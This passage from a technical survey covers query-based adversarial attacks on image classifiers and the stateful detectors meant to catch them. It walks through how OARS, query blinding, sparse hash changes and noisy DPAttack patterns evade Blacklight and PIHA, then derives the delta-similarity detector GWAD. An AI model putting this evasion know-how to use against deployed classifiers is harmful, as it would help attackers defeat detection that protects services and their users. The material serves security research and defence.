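| Gaussian noise | 0% | – | – | – |
| Stronger brightness change | 43% | 24,500 | 481 | 51 |
| Auto-encoder | 76% | 13,400 | 97 | 138 |

Detections fell from 6,377 with unmodified NES to 264 largely because the attack had become shorter, mainly because the researchers had also reduced the number of queries behind each confidence estimate from 50 to 2. The detector still flagged the simple alterations once every 51 queries, its maximum rate. Only the auto-encoder hid a substantial share of the queries, and its user would still have lost 97 accounts for one adversarial example.

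Blinding weakened Boundary Attack even more, with random brightness changes cutting its success rate from 100% to 2%. The attack sets its step size based on how often recent queries kept the wrong label. The brightness changes distorted that rate, so the steps shrank too soon and the attack stalled before it got close enough to the original picture.

Li and colleagues found much the same with Blacklight when they added noise to every query of an attack on CIFAR-10. HopSkipJump succeeded in 95% of 20 runs when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.0001, in 20% at 0.0005 and in none at 0.05. The success rate of the soft-label version of NES fell from 85% to 15% at 0.005 and to zero at 0.01. Noise hides a CIFAR-10 picture from Blacklight only when its standard deviation is above roughly 0.008, and by then NES had almost stopped working.

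Boundary Attack tolerated more noise and still succeeded in 45% of runs at a noise level of 0.01. Blacklight detected every successful run in the test, but a single match anywhere in an attack counted as a detection. The test therefore provides little evidence about an attacker who can continue after some queries are refused.

### OARS: learning from refusals

Feng and colleagues built OARS on the observation that each response reveals whether the new query lies within the detector's threshold of an earlier one, since the service refuses only queries that do. By trying movements of different sizes and measuring how often the service refuses, the attacker can find out how far apart queries have to be to avoid refusal, without knowing which detector is in place.

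OARS has two stages:

1. **Adapt.** The attacker tries out a size for the random noise and notes the share of queries that collide. If too many do, the attacker tries a larger size; if few or none do, a smaller one. This binary search ends near the smallest size that keeps collisions rare.
2. **Resample.** The attacker then runs the attack with noise of that size. When a query collides, the attacker discards it and draws another at random.

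The same procedure sets the length of the attack's step after each estimate. In attacks such as HopSkipJump, OARS also ends the binary search for the decision boundary before the queries come close enough to collide. The OARS version of Square Attack changes several squares at once instead of one.

Enlarging the noise harms the attacker's slope estimate less than blinding does, because the attacker knows the noise and includes it in the calculation. In the two-value example, raising the probe size ε from 0.1 to 0.4 moves the queries to (0.9, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.1). The model returns 0.68 and 0.52, as in the blinded case, but this time the attacker divides the difference by 0.8 and gets the correct slope of 0.2.

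However, the slope of a real classifier varies from place to place, so the average that a large probe measures over a wide region is a poorer guide to the next step.

Hooda and colleagues offer a theorem about this loss of accuracy. Let ∇ be the true gradient and G a table of k noise vectors with standard deviation β, so that G∇ lists the slopes along those vectors. The theorem states that the length of G∇ lies within a fraction η of the length of ∇ with a probability of at least

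1 − 2·exp(−k − (1 + η)/(2β²))

This bound cannot be right, because it approaches 1 as β approaches zero, while G∇ shrinks to zero and so cannot keep the length of ∇. The expression also leaves out the curvature of the classifier's output, which makes large probes misleading. The case for a loss of accuracy therefore rests on the paper's measurements with real classifiers.

The binary search in OARS works only if collisions become rarer, on average, as the noise or the step grows. This is a safe assumption for detectors such as Blacklight that measure a distance between images. The relation is less direct for GWAD, which measures the angles between updates. The attack must also still work at the noise or step size that OARS selects, and whether it does depends on the classifier and the perturbation budget as much as on the detector.

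### Results against four detectors

Feng and colleagues tested six attacks on 100 inputs for each combination of dataset and detector, with a limit of 100,000 queries. Besides CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they used CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits in which the classifier has to identify the person. They also attacked IIoT-SDA, a detector for malware on industrial devices. It arranges a program's bytes as a grid, encodes the grid with a neural network, and rejects queries too close to earlier ones from the same account.

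The ordinary attacks, run for comparison and each stopped at its first collision, never succeeded against Blacklight. Against PIHA, most failed completely and the best had a 39% success rate. Query blinding noticeably helped only Square Attack, which had success rates of up to 35%. Against the image detectors, those successes took an average of two queries, so a lucky early guess had ended the attack before there was much to detect.

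The next table gives the success rates with OARS and, in brackets, the average number of queries in successful attacks, including those used to adapt. NES, HopSkipJump and QEBA had to produce a particular wrong label, while the other three could produce any wrong label.

| Attack | Blacklight, CIFAR-10 | Blacklight, ImageNet | Blacklight, CelebA-HQ | PIHA, CIFAR-10 | PIHA, ImageNet | PIHA, CelebA-HQ | IIoT-SDA, malware |
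|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99% (1,540) | 100% (10,551) | 100% (7,719) | 83% (1,646) | 92% (8,578) | 97% (7,205) | 97% (3,924) |
| Square Attack | 93% (218) | 84% (173) | 96% (211) | 99% (191) | 87% (203) | 100% (227) | 100% (615) |
| HopSkipJump | 82% (1,615) | 50% (27,620) | 77% (31,512) | 76% (2,811) | 91% (29,998) | 90% (30,934) | 100% (985) |
| QEBA | 98% (1,294) | 50% (37,924) | 93% (8,931) | 95% (1,384) | 96% (22,947) | 100% (6,984) | 100% (675) |
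| SurFree | 81% (145) | 93% (1,006) | 98% (167) | 67% (155) | 100% (1,892) | 100% (175) | 98% (455) |
| Boundary Attack | 98% (3,302) | 38% (4,262) | 73% (1,974) | 90% (915) | 46% (1,278) | 70% (683) | 30% (398) |

At least one attack in every column reached a 99% success rate. Blacklight performed best on ImageNet against attackers who saw only labels. HopSkipJump and QEBA each failed half the time there, and needed around 30,000 queries when they succeeded. Even in that setting, SurFree succeeded on 93% of pictures when the attacker accepted any wrong label. Repeating the test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with Blacklight as the defense gave similar success rates, between 83% and 99%.

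The perturbation budgets were fairly large. For attacks that use the ℓ2 norm, the limit was a normalised distance of 0.05. If the normalisation divides by √d, as is usual, this allows an ordinary ℓ2 distance of about 2.8 on CIFAR-10. Untargeted HopSkipJump starts at roughly that distance and ends at a far smaller one. The table does not show how well OARS would work with a much smaller budget, where large probes do more harm.

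Some attacks succeeded by resampling alone. SurFree drew a new direction after each refusal and, without adapting anything, succeeded on 71 to 93% of pictures behind Blacklight. NES, HopSkipJump and QEBA had a 0% success rate this way, because their standard noise is so small that a replacement query collides as the previous one did. Attacks that estimate a gradient therefore need the adapting stage.

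Feng and colleagues did not need OARS to get past the fourth detector, from 2019. They ran the ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10, opened a new account after every ban, and succeeded on 98 to 100% of pictures. HopSkipJump used 21 accounts on average, SurFree three and Square Attack two. Boundary Attack had set off 288 detections in 2019, although it had to produce a particular label within an ℓ∞ budget. Its untargeted version now used 14 accounts. Much of the detector's original protection had come from the length of the attacks available in 2019.

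OARS also adds little to the price of an attack. NES needs about 900 queries on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier and, with OARS, about 1,500 on one defended by Blacklight. At the $1 to $1.50 that commercial services charged per 1,000 queries, the extra queries cost less than a dollar. The largest extra cost was about $18, for HopSkipJump on ImageNet.

A small test with text suggests that the principle applies beyond images. TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with synonyms, always fooled a classifier of film reviews, but Blacklight reduced its success rate to zero. Feng and colleagues then varied the number of edits in each query, the way OARS varies noise, and succeeded on 78% of the texts. But they changed 20% of the words on average, which a reader might well notice.

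### Stricter settings and other hashes

Feng and colleagues tested a stricter version of Blacklight, in which two queries match even if up to 70% of their hash codes differ, instead of half. The false positive rate on about a million small pictures rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Because OARS measures the limit afresh each time, the distances between the attackers' queries grew with the limit, without any change to the attack.

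Changing the size of Blacklight's bins and segments while holding the false positive rate constant left all attack success rates at 80% or more. Replacing its hash with PHash or PDQ, two widely used perceptual hashes, left NES with success rates of 99% and 96%, respectively. Combining Blacklight with PIHA lowered the rates on CIFAR-10 only slightly, to between 63% and 95%. To the attacker, the combination acts like a single detector that refuses queries a little more often.

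### The 2026 attacks on Blacklight's hash

OARS moves queries apart until they really are less alike. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, show that an attacker can sometimes avoid a collision with much smaller changes, because a detector rarely computes the distance its designers have in mind. They describe that intended distance as the smallest difference between any part of one picture and any part of the other:

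D(x, y) = min d(x′, y′), over all parts x′ of x and y′ of y

Computing this for every stored picture would take too long, so a detector compares a sample of parts or their hashes. The minimum distance over a sample can never be lower than the minimum over all parts, so sampling can make similar pictures look different but never the reverse, which helps the attacker. Lee and colleagues call a pair of queries an adversarial example against the measure itself if the queries are close under the intended distance but far apart under the fast substitute.

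The earlier eight-pixel example shows how such a pair can arise. The quantised row was 4, 2, 0, 1, 3, 2, 1, 4, which has six overlapping segments of three numbers. Changing only the third and sixth numbers alters all six segments, because each contains one of the two. None of the hash codes match, even though six of the eight numbers are unchanged.

Lee and colleagues added sparse changes of this kind to the queries of Boundary Attack and evaded Blacklight in its recommended configuration, including its secret salt. Unlike OARS, their attack did not have to probe the detector at length. However, they demonstrated it with an example picture and did not give a success rate over many pictures. They propose a detector that makes the comparison more random and adds a second check on the classifier's answers.

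In their own test, OARS succeeded much less often than in the original. With 20 pictures from each dataset and a limit of 50,000 queries, HopSkipJump with OARS succeeded against Blacklight on 0% of the CIFAR-10 pictures and 35% of the ImageNet ones, and Boundary Attack with OARS succeeded on 0% and 55%. Feng and colleagues had reported 82% for HopSkipJump and 98% for Boundary Attack on CIFAR-10. The difference is far too large to be chance, even with only 20 pictures.

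The most likely reason for the difference is a stricter definition of success. Lee and colleagues report that HopSkipJump needs 20,000 to 24,000 queries without any defence, whereas Feng and colleagues needed only 1,615 on CIFAR-10 with Blacklight in place. An attacker who has to end very close to the original needs accurate estimates, and large probes make estimates less accurate. The near-perfect attack success rates reported in 2023 may therefore not hold for every budget.

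Randomised queries can also get past the hash. *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples* (2023) describes an attack that uses a distribution of noisy inputs and guarantees a minimum probability that an input drawn from it will fool the classifier. Blacklight detected none of the attack's queries in any setting, although Lee and colleagues argue that a stateful detector would probably flag the many similar queries needed to find a suitable distribution.

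In January 2026, Liu and colleagues reported the same detection rate for DPAttack, a hard-label attack that needs far fewer queries. DPAttack moves the pixel values up or down by the same amount and searches for a pattern of these moves that changes the label. It bases its first pattern on the frequencies present in the picture, so it starts closer to success than it would with a random pattern. To evade Blacklight, Liu and colleagues add random noise to each pattern and cap the result so that no value moves further than it would without the noise. The noise changes the hash codes without using extra perturbation budget.

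Two variants of the attack were tested on an ImageNet classifier with a limit of 100 queries, and any detected attack counted as a failure. Without added noise, Blacklight detected 76.5% of attacks with the first variant and 78% with the second, while 24.5% and 22% succeeded. With added noise, Blacklight detected none, and 43% and 41% succeeded. In the same test, it detected HopSkipJump and three other hard-label attacks every time.

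More than half of the randomised attacks escaped detection but ran out of queries before succeeding. A longer attack would leave more stored fingerprints that each new query could match, so the 0% detection rate applies only to attacks of up to 100 queries. That limit may not matter much in practice, since the successful attacks needed only about 40 queries on average.

### A threshold on pairs of queries

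Blacklight and PIHA compare images only in pairs, so a thousand variations of one photograph will pass as long as each differs from all the others by more than the threshold. The 2019 detector averages the distance to 50 neighbours, but attackers can raise that average too by spacing their queries further apart.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner had foreseen that attackers might probe the limit. They calculated that an attacker could learn at most about 5.6 bits about their encoder from each banned account, and concluded that reconstructing the encoder would take thousands of accounts. OARS needs much less information, just a suitable size for each kind of movement. Probing is also cheaper against Blacklight because it refuses queries instead of banning accounts, so an attacker can test the threshold for a fraction of a cent per query. The secret salt does not prevent this, since the attacker can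 still tell from the refusals which queries matched.

A service could try to conceal its refusals. Feng and colleagues considered returning random labels, but an attacker might recognise them from their distribution, and a harmless user who sent the same picture twice could receive a wrong answer. AdvQDet avoids that error by repeating its earlier answer. If the service returns soft labels, though, repeating every probability exactly would reveal the match. Even if the threshold were perfectly hidden, the comparison would not account for how many variations of a picture had come before, so the 1,500th would be tested in the same way as the second.

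## What is delta similarity, and why do attacks leave a mark in it?

OARS evades Blacklight and PIHA because both detectors measure how similar two queries are, and attackers can choose how far apart their queries are. *Mind the Gap* introduced delta similarity in 2025. It measures the angle between one query update and the next, regardless of the distance between queries. When an attacker estimates a gradient with random noise, this angle is almost the same each time, whatever image is being attacked.

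### Three queries, two updates, one angle

Take three consecutive queries x_{i−2}, x_{i−1} and x_i. The update is the difference between a query and the one before it:

δ_i = x_i − x_{i−1}

Delta similarity (DS) is the cosine of the angle between two successive updates:

DS = cos∠(δ_{i−1}, δ_i) = (δ_{i−1} · δ_i) / (‖δ_{i−1}‖ · ‖δ_i‖)

The dot in the numerator stands for the dot product, which is calculated by multiplying the two updates value by value and adding up the results. DS is 1 if the second update points in the same direction as the first, 0 if it is at a right angle to the first, and −1 if it points in the opposite direction. Each query from the third onwards yields one new DS value.

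The two-value example of gradient estimation from the first section began with the queries (0.6, 0.6), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.4).

1. The updates are (−0.2, −0.2) and (0.2, 0).
2. Their dot product is (−0.2 × 0.2) + (−0.2 × 0) = −0.04.
3. Their lengths are 0.283 and 0.2, and the product of the lengths is 0.0566.
4. DS = −0.04 / 0.0566 = −0.707, which corresponds to an angle of 135°.

The fourth query, (0.4, 0.6), adds the update (−0.2, 0.2), and the next DS is −0.707 again. This value is characteristic of NES, and it is exact here because the example used two perpendicular directions of equal length. Real attackers draw their directions at random, but in thousands of dimensions the result is nearly the same.

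The calculation uses only the queries, not the classifier's answers, its structure or the number of classes. The similarity is undefined only when a user sends the same picture twice in a row, because an update of length zero has no direction.

### Random directions in thousands of dimensions

Two random vectors with thousands of values are almost always close to perpendicular, whereas two random arrows on a sheet of paper can form any angle. If the vectors come from the same distribution of independent values, they also have almost the same length. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure.

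If each of the d values in a vector u has mean 0 and variance 1, then ‖u‖² is a sum of d squares that each average 1, so its expected value is d. The length ‖u‖ is therefore close to √d. For normally distributed values in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, the length is about 55.4, with a standard deviation of only 0.7.

The cosine of the angle between two independent vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. Each position adds a term to the dot product that is as likely to be positive as negative, so most of the sum cancels out and its typical size is √d. The product of the lengths is about d. The cosine therefore has a typical size of 1/√d, or 0.018 for CIFAR-10, which makes the angle 90 degrees, give or take about 1.

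The supplement to *Mind the Gap* makes this precise for vectors whose values are all +1 or −1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sum of bounded independent terms can stray from its average, gives

P( |u₁ · u₂| ≥ t ) ≤ 2·exp(−t² / 2d)

Setting t to √(2d · ln d) reduces the right-hand side to 2/d. Both vectors have a length of exactly √d, so dividing the dot product by d turns it into the cosine:

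P( |cos∠(u₁, u₂)| ≥ √(2 ln d / d) ) ≤ 2/d

With d = 3,072, at most one pair in 1,536 has a cosine beyond ±0.072, which means an angle outside 86° to 94°. The true share is closer to one in 16,000.

Attackers usually draw normally distributed values, which have no upper limit, so this form of Hoeffding's inequality does not cover them, but the conclusion still holds. *Geometric representation of high dimension, low sample size data* (Hall, Marron and Neeman, 2005) derives the same behaviour for normal vectors. Since the vectors are all about equally long and nearly perpendicular, the points all lie about √(2d) apart, and any three of them form a nearly equilateral triangle. In the paper's plots of ten such triangles, the shape is unrecognisable in two dimensions, fairly clear in 20 and almost perfect in 20,000.

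### Why HopSkipJump gives −0.5

To estimate a direction, a HopSkipJump attacker queries the model at a series of points around the current picture x:

x + εu₁, x + εu₂, x + εu₃, …

Here ε is the probe size, and the vectors u are independent. In the first section, δ was the probe size, but it now stands for an update. The derivation takes four steps.

1. The updates are δ₁ = ε(u₂ − u₁) and δ₂ = ε(u₃ − u₂).
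2. Multiplying out, δ₁ · δ₂ = ε²(u₂·u₃ − u₂·u₂ − u₁·u₃ + u₁·u₂). The vectors are nearly perpendicular, so every term is close to zero except u₂·u₂, which equals L², the squared length of a noise vector. The dot product is about −ε²L².
3. Each update has a squared length of ε²(L² + L²), again because the cross terms vanish, so each is √2 · εL long.
4. DS ≈ −ε²L² / (2ε²L²) = −1/2.

The angle is 120°. In the triangle picture, the attacker walks along two sides of an equilateral triangle. The sides meet at 60°, so the attacker changes direction by 180° − 60° = 120° at the corner.

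Chen and colleagues draw HopSkipJump's vectors from the surface of a sphere, so the vectors have equal lengths in any dimension, and only the right angles between them depend on a high dimension.

### Why NES gives −0.7071

An NES attacker sends the queries in pairs, on opposite sides of the current picture:

x + εu₁, x − εu₁, x + εu₂, x − εu₂, …

The first update crosses from one side to the other, so δ₁ = −2εu₁. The second leads to the next random point, so δ₂ = ε(u₂ + u₁). Their dot product is −2ε²(u₁·u₂ + u₁·u₁), or about −2ε²L². The first update is 2εL long and the second √2 · εL. Hence

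DS ≈ −2ε²L² / (2√2 · ε²L²) = −1/√2 ≈ −0.7071

and the angle is 135°. The next triplet starts in the middle of the first pair, with the updates ε(u₂ + u₁) and −2εu₂. It gives the same result, so the value repeats at every query until the attacker finishes the estimate and moves to a new picture. An estimate with 50 random directions contains 98 such triplets.

The signature depends on the order of the queries as well as on the noise. Ilyas and colleagues describe two orders. In their pseudocode, the two queries of a pair are consecutive, as above. In their text, the attacker draws half of the vectors first and then adds their mirror images in reverse order. Both orders give the same gradient estimate. But with 50 queries in the second order, 46 of the 48 triplets contain three independent directions and give −0.5, and only the two triplets that span the switch to mirror images give −0.7071.

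Park and colleagues checked the predicted values by recording 5,000 queries from each attack on classifiers for CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. NES produced a strong peak at −0.7071. Most of HopSkipJump's values lay at −0.5, +1 and −1.

### What drops out of the calculation

The picture x appears in neither result, because it cancels out of every update: (x + εu₂) − (x + εu₁) = ε(u₂ − u₁). The probe size ε drops out as well. It multiplies the numerator of the cosine by ε² and the product of the lengths by ε² too. An OARS attacker who makes all the noise 50 times stronger moves the queries 50 times further apart, yet the angle remains 120° or 135°. This holds only for a common factor. If the three noise vectors have different lengths a, b and c but are still perpendicular, the HopSkipJump value becomes

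DS ≈ −b² / √( (a² + b²)(b² + c²) )

With a and c equal to 1, a middle vector half as long gives −0.2 and one twice as long gives −0.8.

If the attacker has to keep pixel values between 0 and 1, the picture still affects delta similarity, though only slightly for most photographs. Chen and colleagues clip every query to that range by default. At a pixel that is already fully black, clipping removes any noise that would darken it further. HopSkipJump's average stays at −0.5, but the two halves of an NES pair are no longer mirror images. If a tenth of the values in a picture are zero and the noise is too weak to push any others out of range, the NES value moves from −0.707 to about −0.704. An entirely black picture would give −0.61.

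### Marks from other kinds of query

The values of +1 and −1 come from HopSkipJump's binary search. Its queries all lie on one straight line, so successive updates point in either the same or opposite directions. The model's answer to each query determines the direction of the next update, so two equal answers in a row give a DS of +1 and two different answers give −1.

Attacks that never estimate a gradient can also produce fixed angles. When a SimBA attacker keeps a change and then tries a new, perpendicular direction, DS is 0. When adding a direction q does not help and the attacker subtracts it instead, a move of −2q follows one of +q, and DS is −1. If neither helps, DS is −0.71 for the move to the next direction. The directions are perpendicular by design, so SimBA would produce these values even in a low-dimensional space. Park and colleagues found the peaks at 0 and −1 for both SimBA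 and Sign-Flip.

These cases partly answer the worry that a detector built around gradient estimation would miss attackers who search at random. Detection depends on whether the search rule forces successive updates into a few fixed angles. Square Attack is less constrained because its patches vary in size and can overlap.

### Harmless queries also average −0.5

When Park and colleagues sent 5,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures to the classifier, the average DS was −0.494, so a DS near −0.5 does not by itself indicate an attack.

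Successive updates tend to point in opposite directions because they share a query. The picture x_{i−1} enters the first update with a plus sign and the second with a minus sign. Suppose a service receives unrelated pictures from one source, and let V be their total variance, summed over all pixel values. The dot product of two successive updates averages −V, and the squared length of an update averages 2V. The ratio of these averages is −1/2 for any distribution and any number of dimensions.

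Three independent pictures from the same source form a triangle whose corners all have the same average angle. The three angles add up to 180°, so each averages 60°. The angle between successive updates is 180° minus the angle at the corner where they meet, so it averages exactly 120°.

So concentration of measure makes nearly every HopSkipJump value land at the main peak of −0.5, whereas harmless values scatter, but it does not determine where that peak is. Park and colleagues plot the distributions and note that harmless values have a high variance, but they do not calculate how narrow the attack's peak should be. That short calculation shows how large the difference in spread is.

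Let c₁₂, c₂₃ and c₁₃ be the cosines between the three noise vectors. They are small, so squares and products of them can be dropped, and for vectors of equal length the HopSkipJump value becomes

DS ≈ −1/2 + c₁₂/4 + c₂₃/4 − c₁₃/2

Each cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√d and the three are uncorrelated, so the standard deviation of DS is √(1/16 + 1/16 + 1/4) / √d = 0.61/√d, which is 0.011 for CIFAR-10. If the attacker draws normally distributed noise instead, the noise vectors differ slightly in length, which raises this to 0.75/√d, or 0.0135. The same method gives 0.5/√d, or 0.009, for the pairs of NES.

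For harmless CIFAR-10 pictures, the supplement gives the spread of DS as "σ² = 0.14828", which would be a variance, but the figure is almost certainly a standard deviation. The cosines of a triangle's angles add up to 1.5 if the triangle is equilateral and to less if it is not, so any scatter in DS pushes its average above −0.5. For independent pictures, an average of −0.494 requires a variance of at most about 0.03, whereas a variance of 0.148 would put the average at −0.473 or higher. The supplement also confuses σ² with σ when it gives the length of a random vector as σ²√d instead of σ√d.

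| Source of the queries | Typical DS | Standard deviation in 3,072 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump, estimating a direction | −0.5 | 0.011 |
| HopSkipJump, binary search | +1 or −1 | 0 at each value |
| NES, alternating pairs | −0.707 | 0.009 |
| Unrelated CIFAR-10 pictures | −0.494 on average | 0.148 |

HopSkipJump's peak is thus about 13 times narrower than the spread of harmless traffic and has almost the same centre. If the supplement's figure were a variance, the standard deviation would be 0.385 and the difference in width would be even greater.

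A single DS value is weak evidence of an attack. About 95% of HopSkipJump's probing values lie between −0.522 and −0.478, but so would roughly 12% of harmless values if they follow a bell curve with the figures in the table. A detector needs a run of values to tell a narrow peak from a broad one, which is why GWAD classifies a histogram of recent values. A detector that only averaged DS would miss HopSkipJump's probing.

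### Effective dimension, or why pictures scatter

DS concentrates less tightly for CIFAR-10 pictures than for the attacker's noise, even though a picture has as many values as the noise, because the values in a picture are far from independent. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, and a few broad patterns, such as overall brightness or a light top half and a dark bottom half, account for much of the difference between pictures.

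Statisticians describe this with principal components, perpendicular directions in the space of pictures arranged by how much the pictures vary along them. The variances along these directions are the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of the covariance matrix. The effective dimension combines them into one number:

d_eff = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

The effective dimension is d if all d eigenvalues are equal and 1 if only one is nonzero. Four eigenvalues of 1 give 16/4 = 4, while the values 9, 1, 1 and 1 give 144/84, or about 1.7, because a single direction dominates. *PCA Consistency in High Dimension, Low Sample Size Context* (Jung and Marron, 2009) uses this quantity, divided by d, to measure how evenly data spread in all directions.

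For normally distributed data, the effective dimension replaces d in the formula for the spread, so the standard deviation of DS is about 0.75/√d_eff. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reports that the first 16 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 principal components hold 72% of the variance. The sum of squared eigenvalues is smallest when those 16 components share that 72% equally, so the effective dimension is at most 16/0.72², or about 31. (The same paper uses distances between nearest neighbours to estimate an "intrinsic dimension" of about 28.) The standard deviation for CIFAR-10 should therefore be at least about 0.135.

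The standard deviation may well be larger, because the first 16 components do not contribute equally. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) reports that the eigenvalues of CIFAR-10 fall roughly as j^−1.35, where j is the eigenvalue's rank. Extending that slope to all components would give an effective dimension of about 8.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.26. This extrapolation is rough because the fit covers only components 11 to 200, which leaves out the largest eigenvalues, and those matter most. The measured 0.148 lies near the lower end of the range from 0.135 to 0.26. Pictures are not normally distributed, so the formula can be expected to give only the right order of magnitude, but it accounts for a spread more than ten times that of the attacker's noise.

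Higher resolution makes the attacker's noise more regular, but it does not do the same for harmless traffic. At ImageNet's 150,528 dimensions, the standard deviation of HopSkipJump's peak shrinks to 0.0016. For harmless traffic, the obstacle is how steeply the eigenvalues fall. Jung and Marron show that when eigenvalues fall as i^−β, lengths and angles become regular in high dimensions only if β is at most 1. With a steeper fall, the first few components keep a fixed share of the variance however many others there are. At β = 1.35, the effective dimension would stay below 10 for any number of pixels. *The Underlying Scaling Laws and Universal Statistical Structure of Complex Datasets* (2023) describes the same structure as CIFAR-10's in various datasets, with about ten large eigenvalues followed by a long power-law decline with an exponent above 1.

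Differences in contrast add to the scatter. Jung and Marron give an example, credited to John Kent, where each vector is normal noise but half of the vectors are longer by a fixed factor. The effective dimension is as high as possible, but the lengths do not settle on one value. Photographs differ in a similar way, since a foggy landscape is closer to the average picture than a chessboard is. By the formula for unequal lengths, a low-contrast picture between two high-contrast ones moves DS towards zero, and a high-contrast picture between two low-contrast ones moves it towards −1.

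An attacker's noise has neither property. The attacker draws every value independently and at the same strength, because the estimate contains no information about the gradient in any direction the noise leaves out. Its angles are so regular because of this evenness, which the attacker needs to probe an unknown classifier.

### What each kind of monitoring ignores

Input-space monitoring ignores the order of the queries and the direction of each change. Update-space monitoring compares each change only with the previous one, ignoring what the pictures show and how far apart they are. Altering the stream of queries can therefore defeat one without affecting the other.

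| Alteration to the attack | Effect in input space | Effect in update space |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all noise by the same factor | Queries move apart and may stop colliding | None, apart from clipping |
| Switch to a different picture | Earlier queries no longer match | Brief disturbance, then the same values |
| Insert one unrelated picture | Attack queries still match one another | Three DS values change |
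| Send the same queries in another order | The same pairs still match | The values can change, as with NES |

The third row follows from the definition, since every query belongs to three successive triplets. When the unrelated picture is in the middle, the two updates are long and point in nearly opposite directions, so DS is close to −1. When it comes first or last, one update is very long and the other is short and unrelated to it, so DS is close to 0.

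Some harmless traffic looks suspicious in both spaces. A fixed camera pointed at a motionless scene keeps sending the same picture with fresh sensor noise. If that noise is independent from pixel to pixel and from frame to frame, the stream has the form x + u₁, x + u₂, x + u₃, and its DS values cluster at −0.5 as tightly as HopSkipJump's. A detector of similar queries would flag the frames too, because they are nearly identical. The argument that harmless values scatter depends on successive pictures being unrelated.

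The two approaches also rest on different constraints. Li and colleagues based Blacklight on the perturbation budget. No successful attack can exceed this budget, so the queries must eventually converge on images very similar to the original. Delta similarity depends only on how the attacker samples along the way, and the budget does not require the attacker to draw independent noise of constant strength or send the queries in a particular order.

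## How is delta similarity turned into a detector, and how accurate is it?

GWAD sorts recent DS values into a histogram and passes the histogram to a small neural network. In *Mind the Gap*'s tests, the network recognised streams of pure attack queries at least 99.42% of the time. It rarely flagged unrelated photographs, but it flagged almost a fifth of consecutive film frames.

### From query to alarm

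GWAD processes each new query in five steps.

1. Compute the similarity. The new query and the two before it give one DS value.
2. Update the window. GWAD keeps the last 256 values, so the new one replaces the oldest. Starting from nothing, it takes 258 queries to fill the window.
3. Sort the values into a histogram. There are 200 bins, each 0.01 wide, between −1 and 1. An extra bin counts values of exactly 1, which occur in HopSkipJump's binary search.
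4. Normalise the histogram. GWAD subtracts the smallest bin count from every bin and divides by the difference between the largest and the smallest. The fullest bin becomes 1 and the emptiest 0. The result is the histogram of delta similarity (HoDS), a list of 201 numbers.
5. Classify it. The network has fully connected layers of 512, 512, 256, 128 and 64 units, followed by seven outputs, or about 539,000 adjustable numbers in total. One output stands for harmless traffic and the other six for particular attacks. Any of the six counts as a detection.

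For example, in a window filled with HopSkipJump's probing queries on CIFAR-10, the DS values have a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.011. The two bins next to −0.5 therefore hold about 80 values each, the next pair outwards about 38 each, and the pair after that about 8 each. The other 195 bins are practically empty. After normalisation, the six occupied bins have values of roughly 0.1, 0.46, 1, 1, 0.46 and 0.1.

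Unrelated CIFAR-10 pictures produce a histogram with almost the same centre, but the values spread over dozens of bins, with about seven values in each of the middle bins. Normalisation again scales the fullest bin to 1, so a spike and a broad, uneven hill have the same height, and the network has to tell them apart by shape.

Ali, Azad and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that the design does not specify how the window is first filled. This matters for short attacks such as Square Attack, which can finish long before an empty window fills.

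### Attacks for training, but no real traffic

Park and colleagues trained the network on 10,500 histograms, 1,500 for each class. For the attack histograms, they ran six attacks against a ResNet-18 classifier, each on ten CIFAR-10 images. Every run continued for 5,000 queries, even if the attack succeeded sooner. They took 150 histograms from random points in each run, or 9,000 in all.

Many of these histograms come from overlapping windows, because a run of 5,000 queries yields only 19 non-overlapping ones. The training set is therefore less varied than its size suggests. Ten pictures per attack may still be enough, since the attack's DS values barely depend on the picture.

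Park and colleagues built the harmless class from simulated DS values rather than real queries. They drew the values from four normal distributions, which combine a mean of 0 or −0.5 with a spread of 0.25 or 0.14, and made 375 histograms from each. They chose these figures after measuring real DS distributions. The supplement calls the spreads variances, but they are more plausibly standard deviations, as with its CIFAR-10 measurement. With a mean of −0.5 and a variance of 0.25, about 16% of the values would fall below −1, which is impossible for a cosine.

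Because the harmless training data is artificial, an operator can train the detector without collecting customers' pictures. But the network learns to classify only broad, single-peaked histograms as harmless. It also has no class for unfamiliar traffic, so it must assign every histogram to one of the seven classes.

Much of GWAD's accuracy comes from the histogram itself. Park and colleagues also tried a support vector machine, which separates classes by the widest possible margin, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares a histogram with stored examples. On ImageNet, the support vector machine correctly classified 84.1% to 100% of the histograms, depending on the attack, and the nearest-neighbour classifier 85.6% to 100%.

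### Detecting an attack and naming it

For the main test, Park and colleagues ran each attack for 100,000 queries against a MobileNet-V2 classifier for CIFAR-10 and another 100,000 against an EfficientNet classifier for ImageNet. Neither classifier was used to train GWAD. All attacks were untargeted and used the ℓ2 norm, and each run continued to its limit of 5,000 queries. GWAD classified histograms at 500 random points in each run, or about 10,000 per attack on each dataset.

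The network used here had learned only from attacks on CIFAR-10, so the ImageNet results also test how well it transfers.

| Attack | ImageNet: detected | ImageNet: named correctly | CIFAR-10: detected | CIFAR-10: named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 100.00% | 90.71% | 99.99% | 98.12% |
| NES | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| SimBA | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 5.60% |
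| Sign-OPT | 99.92% | 62.53% | 100.00% | 98.34% |
| Sign-Flip | 99.42% | 93.68% | 100.00% | 99.26% |
| Boundary Attack | 99.70% | 88.17% | 99.56% | 99.52% |

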